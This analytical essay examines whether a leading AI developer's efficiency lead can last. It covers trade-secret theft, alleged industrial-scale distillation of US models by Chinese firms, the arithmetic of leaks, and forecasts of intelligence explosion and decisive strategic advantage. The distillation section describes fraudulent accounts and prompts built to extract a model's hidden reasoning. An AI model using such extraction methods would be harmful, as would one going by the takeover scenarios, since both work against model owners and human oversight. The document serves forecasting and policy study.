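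Rivals can steal improvements that they couldn't discover by studying a product. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Undetected thefts aren't prosecuted, so the amount of knowledge that spreads this way can't be estimated from prosecutions.

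Rivals also find the same improvements on their own. According to Cloutier and colleagues, every major laboratory was publishing research by mid-2024 on giving models more computation while they answer, so competitors were already working on this when o1 appeared in September. AI agents may make this more common. In Prime Intellect's contest, nearly all of the 18 models came up with similar ideas. If competitors run similar agents on similar training programs, they will probably find many of the same small improvements without any leak.

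Rediscovering an improvement takes computing power, since a developer has to run experiments to learn which ideas work. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. Ho reads this as a sign that the two companies can't get everything they need by copying.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, keeps the good responses and trains its own model on them.

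On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, all Chinese companies, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop quotes their claim that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies allege that DeepSeek has run organized campaigns against four American model families since late 2024, that Moonshot collected millions of exchanges, and that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They describe fraudulent accounts, resellers who hide where requests come from, and prompts designed to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning. They also object that DeepSeek's well-known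 training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data obtained this way. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

The amount of material a company collected doesn't show how much its models gained from it. In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for a report on distillation, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples for an Alibaba model. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms,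 data and model design.

Ho's estimate is closer to the second view. He thinks distillation may reduce the computation needed several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage without removing it. The evidence is patchy. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its own R1, the saving was several-fold on one science test and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test, so relying on a single test can be badly misleading. The open model Olmo 3 beat comparable models with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training recipe.

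Smaller student models also gain less. R1 scored 71.5% on the science test, while a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 7 billion scored 49.1%. Copied answers also can't replace all of a model's own practice on problems. Ho, citing the researcher Nathan Lambert, thinks developers still need that practice for broad reasoning ability.

Quantity is probably not the obstacle. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

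Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, gives a rival the results of the leader's methods without revealing the methods themselves. Suppose a leader has 10 times a rival's computing power and private methods worth another 1.5×, for a lead of 15×. If distillation cuts the computing power the rival needs by a factor of four, the lead falls to 3.75×. When the leader trains its next model with those methods, the rival has to collect a new set of answers, and it can do so only after the leader lets people use that model.

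The leader can therefore limit distillation by keeping its best model for internal use or for selected customers. The three agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers without telling them, but customers suspected by mistake would then get worse answers too.

### Patel's explanation for rapid catch-up

Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2026 that rivals catch up quickly because most progress comes from data. Anyone who can use a model can collect its answers and train on them, but can't learn its developer's training tricks that way. If tricks had produced most of the progress, he reasons, leaders would have stayed further ahead. In his experiment with Jerry Han, better data gave a gain of 12× and better recipes 3.7×, which seems to support his claim that most progress comes from data.

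The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. The makers of the better datasets published them, so rivals didn't need to question a model to get them. A private filter would be as hard to see from outside as a private optimizer, since a model's answers don't show which web pages its developer threw away. The experiment also covered only the main training run, while distilled answers probably help most in the later stages of training.

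Training tricks spread as well. All the recipes in the experiment were public, and so are the transformer and GRPO. The rediscovery of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a clearer counterexample. AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from already-public protein structures, so its advance lay largely in its design. According to Ho, a small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, despite limited information. The rapid copying of o1 also looks like the spread of a training method, although the US agencies date DeepSeek's distillation campaigns to the same months, so copied answers may have helped.

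Data and methods can both spread within months, so we can't tell from a short gap which one produced the progress. Another explanation for the steady gap, from Ho, is that the difference in computing power hasn't changed much either.

Patel's argument fits the larger gaps on private tests, since rivals that copied answers mainly to the kinds of question found on public tests would do best on those tests. But rivals that practiced on public tests without copying anyone would show the same pattern. A successful crackdown on distillation would be more informative, because the gap should then widen if Patel is right. Even a widening gap would be hard to interpret, though, because the United States is also tightening its limits on chip sales to China.

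If Patel is right that training tricks stay hidden, how quickly rivals caught up in the past is a poor guide to what will happen once AI agents start finding hundreds of tricks. A leader could keep those tricks to itself for longer than it has kept its advantage in data. The main reason to doubt that it would is that rivals with similar agents could find the same tricks themselves.

### What a single leak is worth

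The damage from a leak depends on how the improvements interact. Suppose a leader has 12 private improvements that together put it 1.8× ahead. The table compares three cases in which every pair of improvements overlaps slightly, has no effect on each other, or helps each other slightly:

| How the improvements combine | Rival's gain from the first leak | Leader's remaining lead after six leaks | Rival's gain from the last leak |
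|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 1.08× | 1.22× | 1.02× |
| Independence | 1.05× | 1.34× | 1.05× |
| Mutual help | 1.02× | 1.47× | 1.08× |

If the improvements are independent, each leak gives the rival the full 5%, whichever others it already has. If they help one another, the first leak gives the rival only 2%, although the leader would lose 8% if it stopped using the same improvement. Half the secrets then give the rival about a third of the advantage, measured in logarithms. Overlap has the opposite effect, so half the secrets give the rival about two-thirds of the advantage.

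These figures apply only if the improvement works as well in the rival's system as in the leader's. OlmPool showed that it may not, so a rival may gain even less from a leak unless it retunes its system. AI agents would make that retuning easier.

Interactions between improvements protect a leader much better against some ways of copying than others. Rivals usually infer one idea at a time from a product or a remark, so they miss whatever the idea depends on. A stolen copy of the training program contains all the parts, with settings that work together. A senior researcher who changes jobs may remember which parts belong together, even without the code. Interactions hardly matter in distillation, because the rival trains on the answers of the leader's model, which already reflect the whole system.

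### Signs of unpublished efficiency gains

Leading companies almost certainly have unpublished efficiency gains, but the size of those gains is unknown. Amodei, who runs one of these companies, wrote that every leading company regularly finds improvements of about 1.2×. According to Ho, these companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments rather than final training runs, which suggests that papers and rivals' products don't supply everything they need.

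Delays between training and release show hidden capability rather than hidden efficiency, because an unreleased model may be better only because its developer used more computing power. These delays are nonetheless often cited as further evidence of hidden efficiency. The clearest case is GPT-4, with a delay of 218 days, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate about 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Claude Fable 5.

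Differences between companies are more informative. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with far less training computation, which is hard to explain if both developers had the same methods and data. Magic's reported advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro also suggests that developers differ in methods or data, although its size varies greatly with the kind of text. Neither comparison separates the effect of methods from that of data, and the first relies on rough estimates of computation.

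Kimi K2.5 suggests that the companies with the best models may not have the most efficient methods. But some of a follower's apparent efficiency may come from distilling a leader's model, which lets the follower benefit from the leader's computation. To separate the effect of better methods from that of distillation, a leading company could train one model with its private methods and another with the best published recipe, using the same data and the same amount of computation. The ratio of their efficiencies would measure how much of the company's lead could be lost if its methods leaked.

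## Forecasts of how far a leader could pull ahead

At today's pace of research, a leader's advantage will stay modest if rivals keep obtaining its improvements within months. In several forecasts, that pace changes because AI systems take over the research and each gain in efficiency helps find the next. The lead can then grow without limit or fade, depending partly on how well the gains combine.

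### A few large insights or many small ones

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. The book collects their blog posts from late 2008 and a live debate from 2011. Yudkowsky imagined a small team whose AI learns to rewrite its own algorithms, and compared the effect to reinvesting the interest on a bond. He thought the process would either slow to a stop or keep accelerating, since only an exact balance of diminishing returns would keep it at a steady pace.

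Hanson compared this to an imaginary company that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to build better ones. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse and video conferencing in 1968 and used its own tools to improve those tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating an industry. Hanson thought this was because good tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

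After the live debate, Hanson wrote in Overcoming Bias' *Debating Yudkowsky* that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights are. Suppose two equal rivals make discoveries worth 5.8× in total, and luck decides which of them finds each one. If there is only one discovery, its finder leads by 5.8× regardless of how well discoveries stack, because it has nothing to overlap with. If there are 36 discoveries of 5% each, each rival will find about half. The gap will typically be about six discoveries, which is a lead of 1.34× with full stacking and 1.23× with a retained share of 0.7. If the discoveries hardly stack, the rivals stay about level.

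Small insights keep rivals close only if no project finds far more of them than the others. A reader of Hanson's summary raised this objection, suggesting that the first AI researcher to surpass the best human might produce 10 or 100 times as many insights. If the leader finds 30 of the 36 discoveries and its rival finds six, the lead is 3.2× with full stacking. The speedrun's history supports Hanson's view that discoveries are usually small, but large ones occur too, such as the transformer and Brunborg's hints.

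### How research feeds on its own results

Hanson also complained that anyone can build a model of runaway growth by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out diminishing returns. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson included both the mutual speed-up and the diminishing returns in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI systems can do all the work of AI research and that the supply of chips is fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

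In their simplest example, one AI writes one research paper a month, the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and each doubling also doubles the number of AIs. Suppose each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. Two AIs then need three months to write the six papers for the second doubling, and four AIs need four and a half months to write the 18 for the third, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second takes a month and a half and the third just over a month. The times keep shrinking and their total approaches eight months, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency. In practice, physical limits would end the process first.

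In general, the model gives

efficiency ∝ (total research so far)^r

where r is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many AIs share the work. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r − 1)

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but if the first takes a month, efficiency still rises about 30-fold in a little under a year. With an r of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so if the first takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

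Yudkowsky's exact balance corresponds to an r of 1, but the pace of progress changes only slowly when r is near 1. At an r of 1.05, each doubling is just 3% faster than the one before, and progress could look steady for months. A gradual takeoff therefore requires less of a coincidence than he suggested.

### What a lower retained share does to the loop

Imperfect stacking lowers r directly. Suppose that when researchers test each improvement alone and multiply the gains, the product grows with research at a return of r₀. If a share s of the logarithm survives in combination, then

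r = s × r₀

This example assumes that r₀ is 1.5 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes one month, regardless of how the gains combine. A rival follows the same path one month later and copies nothing, so at the end of the first month the leader's efficiency is twice the rival's.

| How the gains combine | Return r | Efficiency gain after a year | Lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stacking (s = 1) | 1.5 | Unlimited within 5 months | Unlimited |
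| Partial stacking (s = 0.7) | 1.05 | 32,000× | 3× |
| Weaker stacking (s = 0.5) | 0.75 | 70× | 1.2× |
| Percentages add | 1.5, then falling | 6× | 1.03× |

The rival stays one month behind in every row, but how far ahead that month puts the leader depends on how fast the leader is improving at the end of the year. If the retained share is below 0.67 (1/1.5), the leader's progress slows down instead of accelerating. The growth-advantage formula in the second section has no such threshold because it leaves out feedback, so a moderate loss from overlap makes the lead only moderately smaller.

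If percentage improvements add instead of compounding, r halves each time efficiency doubles, because each new improvement is a smaller fraction of the total. A higher starting r would only postpone the slowdown. For example, an r that starts at 4 would fall below 1 once efficiency had risen about fourfold.

### Estimates that already include overlap

Forecasters should check where a published estimate of r came from before multiplying it by a retained share. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by Epoch AI, which compared the growth of total efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition, the central estimate of r is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, the central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

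Total efficiency already reflects any loss from overlap, so discounting it for overlap counts that loss twice. For example, multiplying 1.4 by a retained share of 0.7 gives 0.98, which changes the forecast from a speed-up to a slowdown. A discount is justified only if future improvements overlap more than past ones did. That could happen if AI agents concentrate on results that are easy to check, as Cunningham and colleagues expect.

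Eth and Davidson do assume stacking in one later step. The historical estimates mostly cover training, so they raise r by up to 2× to account for improvements made after training and methods that let a model think faster. They state that these gains multiply with those from better training methods, but do not test this. If training alone has an r of 1.4 and the other improvements could add another 1.4, full stacking gives 2.8. If only half of the added part survives, r is 2.1, and if none does, r stays at 1.4. Nobody has measured the joint gain, so this step should include a factor for the share of the added part that survives.

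Counting new abilities as well as efficiency might raise r by up to another factor of 2, and their best guess for r is between 1 and 4. Another weakness is that the feedback loop depends on how much compute a finished AI needs to run, while the image-recognition data measure how much compute developers need to train one.

### Limits from experiments and training time

Past researchers had growing amounts of computing power for experiments, so much of the progress attributed to people in the estimates may have come from the added chips. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. AI researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth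 of the computation, or turn to work that needs few chips, such as improving prompts.

These replies only partly answer the objection. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that researchers may have found many easy improvements only because each new scale of computing made new ones available, a possibility that Gundlach and colleagues' results make more likely. They reduce their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and if r is 2, it takes about 70% as long, so the model doesn't show whether progress would speed up.

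Training time is a separate obstacle, since a new model can take months to train. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, they could train in a third of the time and use the remaining 10-fold gain to improve the model. Reaching 30× takes about 70 improvements of 5% with full stacking, 100 with a retained share of 0.7 and 580 if the percentages add. Shortening training this way therefore depends on the improvements stacking well.

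Millions of AI researchers working at once may also duplicate each other's work or wait for the same results. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, such constraints could delay a technological singularity, the point where growth becomes explosive, even after AI has automated the research. If doubling the number of researchers raised their output only 1.5×, then with an r of 1.5, each doubling of efficiency would take about 6% longer than the last, instead of 21% less time. The historical estimates of r already include the duplication that came with past growth in the number of researchers. An extra discount is fair only because the workforce might suddenly become thousands of times larger, which the historical data do not cover.

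### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson applied a similar feedback loop to whole economies. Once AI systems and robots can do most work, a country can turn output into more labor, which produces more output. Its growth rate then rises with its size. Forethought gives the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the country's starting output, t is time and k sets the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so every doubling takes half as long as the one before. A country that starts out larger grows faster from the first day and approaches infinite output sooner.

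Suppose one economy starts at 2 and another at 1, and k is 1/60 a year:

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 6 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 27 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 29 | 60 | 1.9 | 31 |

Stacking matters less here than in the software model, because a country can add robots and chips as well as ideas. This model assumes that each country invests a fixed share of its output in more AI workers and another in research, and that nothing else, such as land, is scarce. Each doubling then takes 2^(−r/(1+r)) times as long as the last, which is 66% as long when r is 1.5. If a retained share of 0.5 lowers r to 0.75, each doubling takes 74% as long as the last, so growth still accelerates, though software progress on fixed chips would slow down. If percentages add, growth accelerates only slightly. With complete overlap, efficiency stops rising, growth becomes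 exponential, and the ratio between the two countries stays constant.

Trade is a more serious obstacle. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To avoid this, a country or bloc would need to produce more than half of world output. Davidson thinks this is possible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

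No country can make everything it needs, and rebuilding the chip supply chain alone would be very costly. Davidson replies that a leader could separate from its trading partners gradually, or accept a temporary loss of output that rapid growth would soon make up. He considers the spread of technology a much stronger objection. A leading country's companies would compete to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Much of the new machinery would then be located in other countries. Blocking this would take a large, coordinated effort against the companies' own interests.

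He tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it tried to. He thinks it less likely that a single company could, but still "strikingly plausible".

### Can copying keep up with faster research?

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, disagreed with Davidson about copying. In an online exchange, he argued that leaks, spying and the study of rival products happen at human speed. If the leader's research ran 100 times faster, a four-month copying delay would equal more than 30 years of research at the old pace. He also expected fewer leaks, since fewer people would know the secrets.

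The fixed delay from the second section shows how much this matters. A leader that makes 12 improvements a year, each worth 5%, is 1.34× ahead if rivals copy each one after six months. If its research runs 100 times faster and the delay stays the same, it has 600 improvements that rivals lack. Its lead would then be about 5 trillion times with full stacking, or about 800 million times with a retained share of 0.7. No real system has room for such gains, so these figures only show how sensitive the formula is. If percentages add instead, the lead peaks at 31× after six months and falls to 2× by the end of the year, even though rivals still take six months to copy each result.

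Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying too. If AI can design a product from scratch 100 times faster, it should be able to design one from clues at least as quickly. The six-month delay would then shrink to less than two days, and the leader would again be only 1.34× ahead. Kokotajlo replied that this holds only if the copier's AI systems are about as good as the leader's, and that a rival six months behind would have much slower ones.

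Davidson accepted that in a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead could amount to about six orders of magnitude of effective compute, and that rivals might then copy too slowly. He expected them to catch up in software once the leader's progress leveled off. Before then, the leader would have to use its temporary advantage to build most of the world's useful factories and machines. If gains overlap heavily, progress levels off sooner and the leader has less time to build.

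### A decisive lead without a sudden takeoff

Kokotajlo (2019) had argued earlier, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that a single project could pull far ahead even if AI progress was gradual and many projects took part. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its owner take over the world. He assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. In his view, at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest countries could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. An equivalent lead in AI should then be three years at 10 times the speed, or about four months at 100 times. He gave at least a 30% chance that some project would gain such an advantage.

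In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all the public innovations plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets progresses fastest and adds new secrets fastest. It can pull ahead even though the rest of the field makes more discoveries in total. He thought secrets could last long enough for this to happen, noting that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machines secret, but he thought secrets were much more likely to leak from a whole economy than from an AI project.

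He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a serious mistake in the argument by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared two projects that keep everything secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks.

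The correction applies directly to efficiency gains. Suppose a leader's secrets put it 2× ahead of a field that grows 4× a year, so it leads by six months. If the whole field starts to progress ten times as fast, the same 2× is worth only 18 days. To be six months ahead again, the leader would need a lead of 1,024×:

| How gains of 5% combine | Secrets needed for a 2× lead | Secrets needed for a 1,024× lead |
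|---|---|---|
| Full stacking | 14 | 142 |
| Partial stacking (s = 0.7) | 20 | 203 |
| Percentages add | 20 | more than 20,000 |

A leader whose own research also speeds up tenfold could rebuild its six-month lead in about the time it originally took, if nothing leaks and the retained share stays constant. If percentages add, the leader would need about a thousand times as many secrets instead of ten times as many, so tenfold faster research would fall far short.

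Kokotajlo withdrew the original argument, but he still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. His correction also makes measured lags harder to extrapolate. After a general acceleration, a rival that trails by six months today could trail by much less time but by the same factor in efficiency.

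### Forecasts built on a research-speed multiplier

*AI 2027* describes the feedback with a research-speed multiplier, which is how many times faster research goes with AI than without it. With a multiplier of 10, a developer makes ten months of ordinary progress in one month. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes the scenario, in which coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027 and lead to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by early 2028. A Chinese competitor trails the leading American company by about six months. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team considered the scenario's timing one of the most likely, or close to it.

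A forecast that multiplies the usual rate of progress is right only if later improvements stack as well as earlier ones did. The usual rate already reflects how much past improvements overlapped, but a multiplier of 10 fits ten years of discoveries into one, and the later discoveries could overlap more.

For example, let efficiency normally grow 3× a year and physical computation 5× a year. A rival seven months behind then trails by a factor of 4.9. Now research runs ten times faster, first at the leader and seven months later at the rival. After a year, the lead depends on how the additional improvements combine:

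| How the faster discoveries combine | Leader's efficiency gain in a year | Lead over the rival |
|---|---|---|
| As well as past discoveries | 59,000× | 1,600× |
| 70% as well, in logarithms | 2,200× | 230× |
| Each ordinary year's worth adds the same amount as the first | 21× | 5.8× |

In the last row, research is ten times as fast, but the lead is hardly larger than before the speed-up. A forecaster who reports only the multiplier would miss how little the lead grew.

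### How the forecasts have changed

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the original calculations behind *AI 2027* with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which divides progress into three stages. AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments (a skill the team calls research taste), and finally improves itself without human researchers. The new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mostly because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

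Separating coding from research taste matters because faster coding stops helping once experiments occupy all the available chips, while better taste can sustain progress on the same chips by making each experiment more valuable. In the fastest simulations, taste alone improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and each doubling of ability takes less time than the last. In others, progress slows until the developer gets more chips. These two outcomes roughly correspond to r being above or below 1. If new improvements overlapped more than past ones, progress would slow in more of the simulations, and if percentage gains only added, it would probably slow in almost all of them.

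Lifland put the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year at 30%, slightly above the model's 26%. He raised the model's estimate of the chance within three years from 43% to 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing. The model also treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms, although Patel and Han's experiments suggest that data contributed more.

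In 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts back toward earlier dates. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In a later update that year, the project shortened its timelines slightly and estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. It also began to simulate the training runs that developers need before they can use a new improvement. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in its simulations, which is consistent with the objection about training time.

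The same update bases its preferred forecast on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI doubles their speed. He expects the gain above 1× to double every five months, and full automation to correspond to a 20× speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Anthropic's staff surveys implied a 4× speed-up by April 2026. A METR study found only 1.04× to 1.2×, which was probably too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Neither the surveys nor the study measured how well the resulting improvements combine, and programmers working 20 times faster could still add little efficiency if most of their improvements overlapped.

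The update puts the gap between leading American and Chinese models at about seven months, close to the six months in the scenario. This is weak evidence of how large the lead will become, because research in both countries is still far slower than in the later part of *AI 2027*. To apply the model to a race, a forecaster would have to give the rival separate values for computing power, research speed and rate of copying, and check whether the retained share stays constant as research speeds up.
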